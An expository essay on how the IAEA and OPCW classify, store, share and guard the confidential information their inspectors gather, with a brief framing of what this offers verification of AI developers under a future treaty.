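# How the IAEA and the OPCW protect inspected states' confidential information, and what that offers AI verification

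## What inspectors learn and why states want it protected

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) are the two largest international arms-control inspectorates. Their inspectors enter nuclear plants, chemical factories and military sites to check that governments are keeping their treaty promises. They also learn things unrelated to the treaty, such as how a company makes its product or whom it sells to. Over several decades, both organisations have developed rules to stop that information from spreading.

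States that joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons without nuclear weapons promised never to make them. They accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounting, inspection and analysis that covers all nuclear material in peaceful use on their territory. The OPCW verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which entered into force in April 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Each organisation has a permanent staff, the Secretariat, which includes the inspectors and works under a Director-General. The inspected state is the one on whose territory an inspection takes place. It holds the rights and duties under the treaty even when a private company owns the site and the secrets on it.

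### Declarations, inspections, samples and reports

Verification under the CWC begins with declarations, so the OPCW receives business data before any inspector visits a site. Every member must declare its relevant chemicals and facilities each year, a duty the Secretariat restated in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). In Britain, companies, universities and government bodies supply the figures, and the declaration on the past year must reach the OPCW within 90 days of the year's end, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

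Arms-control treaties had seldom affected private industry before the CWC. The Office of Technology Assessment, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), cited the inspection of missile factories under a US-Soviet treaty as one of a few exceptions. In *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, Brock (2000) told Congress on behalf of its audit office that the CWC affected over 300 American companies. By 2015 more than 80 states had chemical plants open to inspection, and the OPCW was carrying out 241 industry inspections a year.

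A visit to a chemical plant follows a set order, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* describes for American companies. The company briefs the team for up to three hours. The inspectors tour the site, follow the process lines, look over the outside of the reaction vessels and the control equipment, and then compare production logs, inventories and delivery records with the declaration. They have up to 96 hours at a plant that handles direct precursors of chemical weapons, and 24 hours at one that handles chemicals industry makes in bulk. Before leaving, they review their preliminary findings with the hosts, and the OPCW issues a final report about two weeks after they return.

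Inspectors may also take samples. In Syria, where OPCW teams are still tracing the former government's chemical weapons, they collected 15 samples from three locations in November 2025 and January 2026. Such samples go to outside, OPCW-designated laboratories. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the Director-General promises to report the results to both the Syrian authorities and the Council, a governing body of member states. The Secretariat also gathered roughly 6,000 documents in Syria during 2025, and in January 2026 it received more than 50,000 additional pages in 34 sealed boxes. A factory inspection yields far less, but the Syrian material shows how much an inspectorate can end up holding.

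Nuclear inspectors work more like auditors. Plant operators keep accounts of the nuclear material in each area of a plant. The opening stock, plus what has arrived, minus what has left, should equal what is there. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, a textbook from the US Brookhaven National Laboratory (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), compares this to a bank statement, except that nuclear material is hard to measure and nearly every measurement carries some error. The IAEA plans its work around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The agency also aims to notice a loss within a set period. For plutonium in spent reactor fuel the standard period is three months, which means four visits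 a year to a reactor.

In 2024 the IAEA worked at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's 2025 totals as nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals checked. The public sees only an annual summary of this work, while member states receive a fuller Safeguards Implementation Report.

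### What else they see

During one of the first American inspections under the CWC, a company moved barrels of chemicals unrelated to the inspection out of its production area and into a storeroom that the inspectors would not enter. Company officials told Brock's office that anyone who identified the contents could have learned confidential business information. Another company covered the labels on its pipes. Records pose the same problem, since a ledger that confirms how many tonnes a plant made may also show who the customers were and how much each one bought.

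Competitors are the obvious beneficiaries, since they could copy a process without paying to develop it or learn whose customers to approach. Brock warned that in the pharmaceutical industry, a sample of the product may be all a competitor needs. American firms had raised such worries before the United States ratified the convention, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* hearings included a session on what the opening speaker called the treaty's "destructive effects" on business. The US government used its right under the convention to reject individual inspectors, blocking Cuban and Iranian nationals, and stationed an FBI official at inspections for counterintelligence.

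The stakes are higher at a uranium enrichment plant, which raises the share of uranium-235 by passing uranium gas through centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that operators connect by the hundred or the thousand into a "cascade". An inspector can check that nobody is removing uranium by weighing and sampling the steel cylinders that enter and leave. But the IAEA must also detect whether the plant is making weapon-grade uranium. How easily the plant could do so depends on the piping inside the cascade, for example on whether electronically controlled valves can redirect the gas. An inspector who studies the piping also learns how the operator has connected the machines, an engineering problem that can take years of research to master, according to Rosenthal and colleagues.

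The agency needs access to the cascade hall because a small part of a commercial enrichment plant, if rearranged, would be enough for a weapons programme. Engineers measure enrichment capacity in separative work units, and it takes about 5,000 to 6,000 of them to turn natural uranium into enough material for one bomb. Large commercial plants have capacities in the millions of units a year. Even a plant with a capacity of one million units a year does the amount of work needed for one bomb in about two days.

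A rival company would like to see inside an enrichment plant, but a government that wants nuclear weapons would gain much more from it. In 1974 A.Q. Khan stole centrifuge technology from a plant in the Netherlands belonging to URENCO, a European enrichment company. Pakistan based its nuclear-weapon programme on that technology, and Khan later sold it through a clandestine network that supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea. Khan was not an inspector, but an inspectorate that let similar knowledge leak would contribute to the proliferation it exists to prevent.

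A military planner, by contrast, wants to know which building holds the material, how deep it lies and where the entrances are. The IAEA (2026) told its board that after the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities, it lost track of the material Iran had previously declared there. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, complained that an IAEA report gave much less detail on the location of Iran's enriched uranium than the Director-General had given in interviews. Outside analysts want such detail to judge how close Iran is to a weapon, but someone choosing targets for the next air strike would want it just as much. The attacks are not evidence that anyone misused inspection data, because the locations of Iran's main plants had been public for years. But the general suspicion that inspections will be misused has some basis, because in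 the 1990s US intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

### How much a state must disclose

A state has to show enough to convince other governments that it is complying, and the inspectorate has to promise to keep the rest secret. If the promise is weak, states will look for reasons to show less. The OPCW adopted its detailed Policy on Confidentiality in 1997 and has since amended it. The policy treats verification and secrecy as compatible, because good verification procedures can also protect secrets (OPCW, 2017).

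That is somewhat optimistic. Rules meant to protect a factory's know-how can also spare a government embarrassment. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that because the details of safeguards are confidential, the IAEA finds it hard to alert its members when it misses its own inspection goals, or when a state fails to present nuclear material for checking. Those members rely on safeguards for their own security and have good reason to ask how well they work.

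The OPCW policy sorts information by its relation to the treaty. Some information is relevant to compliance and the state must provide it, such as the quantity of a listed chemical that a plant produced last year. Other information is irrelevant but reaches the inspectors anyway, because the state shows it to prove something or because someone happens to notice it, like a customer's name in a ledger. The state denies access to the remaining irrelevant information, such as the contents of certain barrels.

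OPCW inspectors may ask only for what their mandate requires, and their report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. If they come across sensitive information that is irrelevant to compliance, they may not record it or pass it on. If any of it reaches The Hague by accident, it goes into the highest of the OPCW's three classification tiers unless the inspected state decides otherwise. Inspectors must also respect a denial of access that is consistent with the state's rights and obligations under the convention, but the state must still demonstrate its compliance, by other means if necessary.

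It matters who decides what is relevant, because a government with something to hide will naturally call it irrelevant. The OPCW leaves the decision largely to judgement in the particular case. Its policy forbids states to use confidentiality to conceal a violation, but an inspector who is refused access has no direct way of telling whether the state is protecting a trade secret or hiding a violation. Some information, such as the piping of a centrifuge cascade, is both highly relevant and highly secret. If inspectors need to know about it, somebody has to guard what they learn.

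### Two lines of defence

An inspectorate can protect a secret by preventing its inspectors from collecting it or by guarding the information once they have it. The CWC's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, provides for the OPCW to do both.

Prevention means that inspectors request only the information they need, remove as little as possible from the site, and may keep photographs and plans locked up at the plant if they need them only there. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement similarly lets a state ask the agency to examine especially sensitive design information at the plant instead of sending it to Vienna, and states often do this for centrifuge plants. Managed access, under which an inspected state limits what inspectors see but still lets them check compliance, is also a form of prevention. Guarding covers everything that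 happens once inspectors have the information, from secure storage and staff secrecy agreements to investigating leaks.

Keeping documents at a plant prevents them from leaking from headquarters, but it leaves the inspectorate with nothing to re-examine or show to other governments if a doubt arises later. The inspectorate can answer such doubts with archived evidence, provided that states trust everyone who handles it. Some information always leaves the site. The OPCW defines information so broadly that it includes dust on a filter, an inspector's clothes, and whatever people pick up merely by being on site. Inspectors also remember what they learned, so the Confidentiality Annex binds them to silence even after they leave the job.

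The Secretariat shares confidential information on a need-to-know basis, which means a person gets a piece of information only if a specific task requires it. Even a senior official with a spotless record is not entitled to see a plant's drawings if the official's work does not involve that plant. Under the OPCW annex, every post has a written description of the confidential information, if any, that its holder needs. A state also receives at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared for confidential information about activities on its territory.

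The OPCW treats a document's sensitivity and who may read it as separate matters. A document's classification reflects the damage that disclosure could do, or the advantage it could give someone, and determines how carefully a holder must protect it. Who may read the document depends on its subject and on what they need it for. For example, a state may place its annual declaration in the highest tier, but the Secretariat must still routinely provide it to the other members, because they need it to satisfy themselves that the state is complying. A much less sensitive working paper may never leave one office. Some very sensitive information therefore reaches more than 190 governments, and each of them has to protect it.

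A treaty on advanced AI would raise the same problem for AI developers. Their main secrets are their training methods and their model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Could inspectors check what a developer has built and how it is using it without taking those secrets with them?

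## How the OPCW classifies and handles confidential information

A process flow diagram shows a chemical plant's reactors, tanks and pipes in the order in which materials pass through them, often with temperatures, pressures and flow rates. OPCW inspectors use it to follow the process lines and to check that the plant makes what its owner has declared. A competitor could use it to copy the process. Most of the OPCW's rules on confidential information apply when such a diagram goes from a plant to the archive in The Hague.

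### What makes the diagram confidential

The OPCW's confidentiality policy starts from Article VIII(5) of the CWC, which requires the organisation to verify "in the least intrusive manner possible" that still lets it do the job properly and on time. The OPCW may request only the information it needs, and it must take every precaution to protect what it learns about civil and military sites.

Part A of the OPCW's Confidentiality Annex describes these duties in more detail. The Secretariat must store confidential information securely and, as far as effective verification allows, in a form that does not reveal which plant it describes. The Director-General is primarily responsible for meeting these duties and reports on them every year to the Conference, the meeting of all member states.

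Under the annex, information becomes confidential when the state that supplied it, and to which it refers, designates it as confidential. Otherwise, the Director-General can do so if he or she finds reason to expect that a leak would damage the state or the working of the convention.

The test is stricter for the Director-General, who has to weigh the possible damage and the advantage someone might gain against the needs of effective verification and the benefits of informing the public about the convention. A government may consider the same factors but doesn't have to, so the diagram is confidential if the plant's government wants it to be.

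### The three tiers

The OPCW sorts confidential information into three tiers according to the harm that a leak could do.

| Tier | Harm from unauthorised disclosure | Typical contents | Handling inside the Secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Prejudicial to the convention's effectiveness or credibility, or to the interests of a state, a company or a citizen | General reports on verification; routine confidential correspondence; less sensitive working papers | Access on a need-to-know basis; a record of each reader, with date and time |
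| OPCW Protected | Possible substantial damage to the same interests | Inspection reports; inspection plans; unpublished technical information about production processes | As for Restricted, plus an explicit link to the reader's professional duties |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage to the convention, or to national security or commercial secrecy | Process flow diagrams; site plans and photographs; samples and their results; customer lists with quantities sold | As for Protected, plus written authorisation case by case, a colleague's consent to copying, and continuous tracking of who holds the material |

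The policy does not define the line between prejudice and substantial damage, so officials have to rely on its examples, which overlap. The diagram is a standard example of Highly Protected material, but it fits equally well under "unpublished technical information about production processes", which is an example of Protected material. Annual declarations appear among the examples for all three tiers, and the government submitting a declaration decides which tier applies. One state may therefore mark figures as Restricted while another marks the same kind of figures as Highly Protected.

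### Who decides, and for how long

Whoever supplies the information has the authority to classify it. When the plant's government shows the inspectors the diagram, it can name a tier that applies immediately. The government and the OPCW may also have set the tier earlier in a facility agreement, a standing arrangement for inspections of a particular site.

If nobody names a tier, the inspectors must treat the diagram as Highly Protected until the government tells them otherwise. This default is sensible because an inspector can seldom judge what a drawing is worth to a competitor. Too high a classification wastes some effort and the government can lower it later, whereas nobody can undo a leak. When a government sends an unmarked document directly to The Hague, the Director-General or a delegate assigns a provisional tier and promptly consults that government.

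If a plant diagram stays on site, as it can in most inspections, the Secretariat has nothing to classify. Inspectors may remove information that the inspected state's government considers confidential only if the government consents or has received a copy, so it can keep track of what has left. However, the government cannot keep a fact out of the preliminary findings if the inspectors, after consulting it fully, still maintain that the fact is relevant to compliance.

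A document must be classified at least as highly as the most sensitive information in it. If an inspector writes a report that would normally be Protected, but one paragraph reproduces reaction conditions from the Highly Protected diagram, the whole report must be marked Highly Protected. The inspector can mark each paragraph separately or move the sensitive part into an annex, which makes the rest easier to release later, but the document as a whole keeps the higher mark. Analysts may even have to classify a report above all its sources, because facts can reveal much more in combination than separately.

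A government that supplies information can set a date when its classification expires. Otherwise, the classification lasts indefinitely. The Secretariat cannot lower or remove the classification without that government's written consent, even if the information is in a document the Secretariat wrote. Another member state that has received the document, or a Secretariat official of branch-head rank or above, may request a change but must show a clear operational need. If the supplying government asks for a change, the Secretariat makes it.

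Governments have this veto because they would be less willing to hand over a diagram if a later Director-General could decide that it was no longer sensitive. The veto also invites over-classification. If a government chooses too high a tier, the Secretariat has to handle the extra authorisations, copying controls and secure storage. Years later, the government gains little by answering a request to declassify an old drawing. The policy encourages everyone to review old classifications, partly to reduce the amount of formerly sensitive material in the archive, but it sets no date on which classifications expire unless renewed.

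It is hard to tell how common over-classification is. The OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026) reports that 13.8 per cent of the 2,588 documents governments had submitted through its electronic exchange system by April 2026 were unclassified, but the OPCW built that system to carry classified documents, so a high share of them is to be expected. A breakdown by tier and an independent judgement of whether the tiers were justified would be better evidence.

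### Controls on staff and copies

Once the diagram is in The Hague, the Secretariat stores it under a code instead of the plant's name, so that someone who comes across it cannot easily connect it to a company. An experienced chemist might still recognise the process, so the main protection has to come from limiting who can open the file.

An analyst who needs the diagram to check an inspection report has already signed a secrecy agreement, as every Secretariat employee must. For Highly Protected material, OPCW policy also requires written authorisation in each case. Only certain senior managers can grant it, and only to people they supervise. The manager must establish that the diagram is directly relevant to the analyst's duties. The Director-General makes the final decision in any dispute over need to know.

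The plant's government will already know about the analyst by then. The Secretariat keeps a register of employees who regularly work with confidential information about each state. It must give a government 30 days' notice before clearing someone, and before any new appointment or reorganisation that would give staff such access. The government can raise concerns during that time, but the Director-General makes the decision.

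The Secretariat records who has access to the diagram, with the date and time. Staff log on to the classified computer network individually so that nobody can open a file under a colleague's name. The Secretariat has to audit the access records regularly. An analyst who wants a copy of the diagram normally needs the registered consent of an authorised senior colleague, who may insist that another employee supervise the copying. Each copy carries a number, and the Secretariat records who receives it. Spare copies go back to a filing clerk, who files or destroys them and records this. If a copy goes missing, the Secretariat has to investigate the loss as a possible breach of confidentiality.

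Similar rules apply when confidential information must be shared outside the Secretariat. Outside laboratories that test samples, for example, must sign their own secrecy agreements, and the Secretariat informs the state concerned. Outside recipients may pass confidential information on only to people who also need it and have written authorisation from the Director-General or a delegate.

Logs and numbered copies help investigators work out who could have leaked a document, and employees who know this may be more careful. But these measures do little to stop an authorised reader from memorising the important parts of a diagram. The Secretariat tries to reduce that risk through training, and it considers each employee's record of protecting confidential information in performance reviews.

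Computer administrators pose a different problem, because their accounts often give them access to files unrelated to their work. In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) described a new tool that manages and monitors these accounts according to the need-to-know rule. The OPCW also reported a high volume of cyberattacks, many sophisticated and aimed at specific members of staff. An attacker who takes over an employee's account gains all of that employee's access, and the log will record the attacker as an authorised reader.

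After an intrusion into its building in December 2021, the OPCW also reviewed its physical security, and in 2024 it finished a secure entrance lobby with new turnstiles and floor-to-ceiling glass. It estimated that the remaining work needed to meet the United Nations' minimum security standards would cost €6 million. Half of that was for a new perimeter fence and equipment to detect intruders, and the OPCW had secured a contribution of only €1 million towards that half.

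The Office of Confidentiality and Security supervises the daily handling of documents, and a separate Office of Internal Oversight audits it, so the people who run the system do not assess their own work. Audits help only if management acts on them. In its report for 2024, the OPCW stated that management had implemented 66.4 per cent of the internal auditors' recommendations from the previous five years. That figure covers every subject the auditors examined, so the rate for confidentiality may be higher or lower. The audits listed in the report for that year concerned contracts, purchasing, education grants and risk management, but the list is not complete.

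### From hand delivery to electronic exchange

Documents can also leak on their way to the archive, so for many years the OPCW had people deliver them by hand. According to OPCW (2008) guidance for the government offices that prepare declarations, an accredited representative made an appointment and brought the document to a particular room at headquarters. Two staff members checked the representative's identity card, and a signed consignment note served as a receipt. The OPCW asked governments not to use email, ordinary post, couriers or unsecured fax, because it could not guarantee that nobody had read the contents on the way.

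When the OPCW circulated a confidential paper for a meeting of member states, each state could collect one copy, and the Secretariat's staff had no authority to make more.

The OPCW's *Secure Information Exchange (SIX)* (2014) announced an electronic way to exchange classified information. At the time, physical exchange was the only authorised route. Governments sent papers to The Hague by diplomatic pouch, which could be slow enough to delay the evaluation of declarations and the planning of inspections. Any replacement had to meet the conditions the policy sets for every transmission: the document must reach the right destination, unauthorised people must be unable to read it, and the recipient must be able to verify who sent it.

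Governments have adopted the system slowly. The OPCW (2015) counted 28 registered states and 47 users in the year after the launch. By April 2026 there were 69 states, a little over a third of the membership, and 137 users. Those states submit a disproportionate share of declarations, since 42 of the 72 annual declarations on past activities that the Secretariat had received by then came through the system (OPCW, 2026). Eleven outside laboratories also use it.

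The OPCW has also begun to send more material out electronically, under terms that it amended in 2025, but this did not require a new confidentiality policy. The 2017 text of the policy incorporates changes from 2000, 2005 and 2017. There is no sign of a later amendment, although the evidence is thin. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*, a research catalogue, lists none among its 25 most recent entries, which cover only the seven weeks to early November 2026. The more visible changes since 2017 have been administrative, such as the amended terms for electronic exchange and a separate policy, in force since 2024, for protecting the Secretariat's unclassified information.

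### What every member state receives

The one large exception to all these access controls is the compliance data that the Secretariat must routinely share with every member state. Under the OPCW annex, this data covers the initial and annual declarations, general reports on verification results, and anything else that the convention requires every member to receive.

The policy describes this as an unconditional need to know. The Secretariat must send the material, whatever its classification level, without further internal approval. For Protected and Highly Protected material, the Secretariat should record how many copies it made and who received them.

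Without this exception, governments would have to rely entirely on the Secretariat's assurance that their rivals were complying. A government that knows from its own sources about a neighbour's plant can tell that the plant is undeclared only if it sees the neighbour's declaration. But the exception also means that a company's production figures may reach officials in countries where its competitors operate.

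The process flow diagram would normally not be distributed this way, because the inspectors obtained it during a visit and it was never part of a declaration. Another government that wanted to see it, for instance to settle a dispute over compliance, would need specific clearance from the Director-General or a single senior delegate, as well as the agreement of the state that the diagram concerns.

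In practice, other governments do not always receive a declaration in full. The Secretariat used the electronic system to send redacted declarations to 35 states twice in 2025, according to the OPCW's 2026 update. Redaction can remove commercial details not needed to judge compliance, but it again raises the question of who decides what other governments need to see.

Once the copies have gone out, their safety depends on some 190 governments. Each must protect OPCW material at least as well as it protects comparable national secrets. A country with weak rules for its own documents can therefore meet the OPCW standard and still protect a foreign company's data poorly. The policy allows for differences in practice between countries.

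The Director-General can ask a government how it handles the information, and the policy suggests that all members could report on this regularly. The government must reply, if necessary naming the people who received the material. This gives the OPCW information it can use after a leak, but as a routine check it relies on the government's own account. The policy provides no equivalent to the inspection of a chemical plant, where a team compares the declaration with the records and equipment on site.

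The OPCW recorded 10 errors by member states in handling confidential information in 2024, down from 25 the year before, and linked the fall to training its staff had given at regional meetings. Training may well have helped, but the OPCW can count only the errors it learns of, and it would probably never hear about a declaration left on a desk in a foreign ministry. Its report does not describe how serious the errors were or whether anyone unauthorised saw the documents.

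Under the policy, the Director-General's yearly report to the Conference on confidentiality should cover the estimated number of confidential items that the Secretariat received, produced and distributed, the number of staff clearances, any reported losses, and any breaches or alleged breaches. With those numbers, readers could at least compare errors with the volume of material. The confidentiality section of the general annual report for 2024 provides no such totals.

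### When classification limits scrutiny

Most of the documents an outsider would need to check an OPCW finding are confidential. Inspection reports and accounts of anomalies at a plant are typically classified as Protected, and sample results as Highly Protected. A state with something to hide therefore has an interest in keeping these documents confidential.

The OPCW's policy bans using classification to conceal a violation. This ban has some force inside the organisation, because inspectors can report a relevant fact over the inspected government's objections and other members still receive the data they are entitled to.

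The public has much less access. The Director-General may publish even unclassified information about a state only if that state requests it or consents. To release confidential information beyond the OPCW and its member governments, for example to another international organisation, the Director-General first prepares a proposal and removes sensitive details that the recipient does not need. If the information came from a state or refers to one, the Director-General must also obtain that state's written consent, and the proposal then normally goes to the Executive Council or the Conference. States may not withhold consent to avoid their obligations under the convention, but it is unclear from the policy whether the member states could approve a release that the state concerned had refused.

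The Secretariat can also classify its own papers. Information about its internal decision-making may be classified as Restricted if disclosure might make the OPCW less effective, and the criteria for all three tiers include harm to the convention's credibility. A memo showing that inspectors disagreed about a finding, or that their managers overruled them, could harm that credibility because it is accurate. The Director-General makes the final decision on how to classify such a memo, even if it criticises their own decisions.

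Inspectors need some of this material kept private so that they can argue over a draft without worrying that a government will quote an abandoned hypothesis as the real conclusion. A draft report on compliance can also be more sensitive than the final version. But when a finding is already in dispute, this secrecy means outsiders have to take it on trust, and an employee who believes it is wrong may see a leak as the only way to have the evidence examined. Internal papers of this kind were at the centre of the dispute over the OPCW's investigation at Douma in Syria.

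## How the IAEA protects safeguards information

In 1997, the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states, adopted two papers that serve as the agency's counterpart to the OPCW's confidentiality policy. Outsiders know these papers, GOV/2897 and GOV/2959, mainly through summaries and quotations. The legal duties behind them are older and fully public.

### From the Statute to the model agreement

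Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, forbids the Director-General and staff from disclosing any industrial secret or other confidential information they learn through their work. It also forbids them from taking instructions from anyone outside the agency, so inspectors may not gather information for their home governments.

The agency as a whole took on similar duties in its 1965 safeguards rules, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. It had to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It could pass specific information about a country to the Board, and to employees who needed it for safeguards work, but "only to the extent necessary". It could also publish summarised lists of items under safeguards if the Board approved. It could publish more only if every state directly concerned agreed.

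In 1971 the IAEA produced INFCIRC/153, the model for the safeguards agreements that states without nuclear weapons sign under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Paragraph 5 keeps most of the 1965 wording but now also requires the agency to get the consent of the states concerned before publishing even summarised figures on nuclear material. Paragraph 8 limits the agency to the minimum information it needs, and lets a state show especially sensitive design information on its own premises. Under paragraph 9, the agency must get a state's consent before assigning an inspector to it, and must arrange visits to protect any secrets the inspectors learn. Iran's ambassador quoted many of these provisions from Iran's own agreement in a long letter about leaks, which the IAEA published as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021).

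National regulators take these promises into account. An American company may ask its government not to send a particularly sensitive document to the IAEA. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, officials weigh the company's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate, and also consider the IAEA's duty to take every precaution to protect the information.

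The model agreement does not specify the precautions or what should happen if a secret gets out. Governments seem to have accepted this for 25 years. As late as 1996, Spain told other member states that the agency had never had a problem with confidentiality.

### The Additional Protocol negotiations

In 1991 the IAEA reported that Iraq had violated its safeguards agreement, and spent the next several years looking for ways to detect undeclared nuclear work. This led to the Additional Protocol, a supplement to the safeguards agreement that requires a state to report much more, including exports of specialised equipment and some research that involves no nuclear material, and to open more places to inspectors. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency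 Safeguards* (2025).

Governments wanted better protection for the much larger amount of information they were about to hand over. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, report that the Secretariat's first two drafts had no article on confidentiality. Mexico asked for one, and the third draft required "a stringent regime" without describing it.

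Japan objected in July 1996 that the draft had no mechanism for protecting information, whereas the CWC had an annex on the subject. Japan later proposed that the IAEA's rules cover the handling of information, conditions of employment, protective measures and procedures after a breach. These closely match the four parts of the CWC annex.

Several delegations worried that IAEA employees would leak information. Germany wanted every member state to treat a leak by IAEA staff as a violation of its own secrecy laws, which would have let prosecutors pursue an inspector who had gone home. Brazil argued that the agency should be given less information because former inspectors would be difficult to prosecute. South Korea proposed an independent commission of a few states to check that inspectors followed the rules. None of these ideas appears in the final text.

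The Secretariat wanted the protocol to contain only a clear duty to protect confidential information, because the practical measures would need constant updating, and the negotiators largely agreed. Article 15 requires the agency to maintain a stringent regime against disclosure, with rules on handling information, staff employment and breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. Article 14, which covers communications between inspectors and their offices, requires the agency to take account of sensitive information when it transmits data.

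Britain proposed deleting wording it considered unnecessary, but Germany, Iran, the United States and others kept it so that the regime would cover everything the agency learns, whether under the protocol or the older agreements. States that have never accepted the protocol therefore benefit from the regime too.

The Secretariat submitted GOV/2897 in February 1997. The Board generally endorsed it in March but asked for a supplement. In May the Board approved the model protocol and told the Director-General to keep the confidentiality rules up to date. A group of experts chaired by Steven McIntosh of Australia reviewed a draft of the supplement in November. The Secretariat then submitted a revised version as GOV/2959, which the Board adopted.

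Because the details are outside the treaty, the Board can tighten a rule without asking every state to ratify an amendment. But this also gives inspected states fewer rights they can insist on. The OPCW's annex, as part of the CWC, guarantees a state advance notice of staff access, whereas Article 15 guarantees only that the IAEA will have rules on certain subjects.

### What outsiders know of the 1997 regime

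Under the two papers, a state may ask the agency to classify a particular document as safeguards-confidential, and the agency then needs that state's consent to declassify it. This resembles the veto that governments have at the OPCW, and gives them the same incentive to over-classify. The scope of the right is less clear. The letter that the IAEA circulated for Iran describes it as covering particular documents, but also mentions Iran's repeated requests that the agency treat everything its inspectors gather in the country as confidential.

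Under the IAEA's staff regulations, employees may not pass on unpublished information except in the course of their work or with the Director-General's authorisation. They also may not use it for private advantage or publish anything based on it without written approval. These duties continue after they leave. Everyone signs a confidentiality undertaking before gaining access to information and again when they leave, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Departing employees must also affirm that they hold no confidential safeguards documents.

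A signed affirmation makes it harder for someone to claim later that they kept a document by accident. But the agency has to trust that the employee is telling the truth, and it has less power over people who no longer work for it. Germany's proposal would have addressed this by involving national courts.

The agency's public accounts reveal little about how it classifies information. Its 2025 report refers to "higher classification levels" and its 2014 paper to rooms for "highly confidential" material, but neither defines a level or gives examples. The operator of a uranium enrichment plant has to rely on its government to find out about the IAEA's levels, or trust the agency, whereas a chemical company can look up the OPCW's. A spy would probably gain little from reading the IAEA's definitions, and the OPCW has published its own for years.

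### Access inside the Department of Safeguards

Much of the IAEA's work is unrelated to inspections, so its Department of Safeguards runs its own information security. Only employees who need the department's information for safeguards duties have access to it.

In practice, that can still give analysts access to a lot of information. For every state with a safeguards agreement, the department has a "State evaluation group", which brings together the state's own reports, inspection results, satellite images, trade data and information from other governments, and looks for inconsistencies between them. A satellite image may show a building that is missing from the declared map of a site, or a scientific article may describe experiments with nuclear material that the state has not included in its inventory. Analysts would miss such inconsistencies if each could see only one kind of information.

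The group's report then goes to a division director, a departmental committee and its subcommittee, and a section that reviews quality. Each review reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion but increases the number of people who see the report. The IAEA acknowledged these competing demands in 2014, when it listed both keeping information confidential and making it available for "collaborative analysis" as aims of information security. A leak of a group's files could expose much of a country's nuclear programme, which would do more damage than the leak of a drawing from one plant.

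United Nations guards protect the building in Vienna. The department controls access to its floors and keeps classified papers in safes inside secure offices. In 2023 it began replacing the system that controls entry, alarms and video monitoring, and expected to finish in early 2026.

The department's computer network has been separate from the agency's general network since at least 2014. The department encrypts laptops and USB sticks and logs all activity on its systems. It keeps more highly classified information on systems isolated from the internet. This isolation makes a remote attack much harder, but it does little to prevent a leak by an insider. Staff also have a chatbot that runs offline on the agency's premises, so their questions do not go to an outside AI company.

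Governments can send their declarations through a secure web portal that the IAEA launched in 2017. By June 2025, 127 states were using it, about two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. A much smaller share of states use the OPCW's equivalent. Cameras and radiation sensors at some nuclear plants also transmit data directly to the IAEA's offices, so a growing amount of information reaches the agency without an inspector carrying it.

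The department's own experts, the agency's internal oversight office and outside auditors all check these arrangements. Governments learn much less about the results. The Secretariat sent papers on the confidentiality regime to the Board in 1998, 1999 and 2002. It now covers information security in a yearly report to the General Conference, the meeting of all member states. The conference requests that report in resolutions such as the IAEA's *Strengthening the effectiveness and improving the efficiency of Agency safeguards* (2024).

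The IAEA's 2025 report devotes five paragraphs to protecting safeguards information. It mentions a rise in attempted intrusions and better tools for detecting them, but gives no number of incidents, losses or suspected breaches, so an inspected state cannot tell from it whether protection improved during the year. The OPCW, by contrast, publishes a count of its members' errors in handling confidential information, though the count is incomplete.

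### How information leaves the Secretariat

The inspected state receives regular statements about the IAEA's activities and conclusions. Other governments learn the results mainly through the IAEA's Board of Governors. The IAEA sends some samples to outside laboratories, which belong to a network of 26 in 13 countries and the European Commission.

The Board takes note of the annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which covers all states, and then authorises publication of a short statement and a summary. It did so for the 2024 report in June 2025. The statement groups states by type of agreement. A reader can learn that the agency found no sign of diversion in a whole group of countries, but can learn very little about any single plant.

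Country reports contain much more. The Director-General writes them about states where serious questions remain open, and has written one on Iran every quarter. Sometimes the Board asks for detail. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) responded to a request for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of possible undeclared nuclear material, including a full account of Iran's cooperation. The IAEA named three locations in the report, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and assessed that they had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s.

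Governments get such reports through GovAtom, a website for member states. It runs on the agency's general network, which is less well protected than the department's own system, where the reports are drafted. According to Iran, GovAtom has more than 1,000 users from all the member states, including some who no longer work at their country's mission in Vienna. The reports are written for the Board, which has only 35 members, so most of the governments with access do not sit on it.

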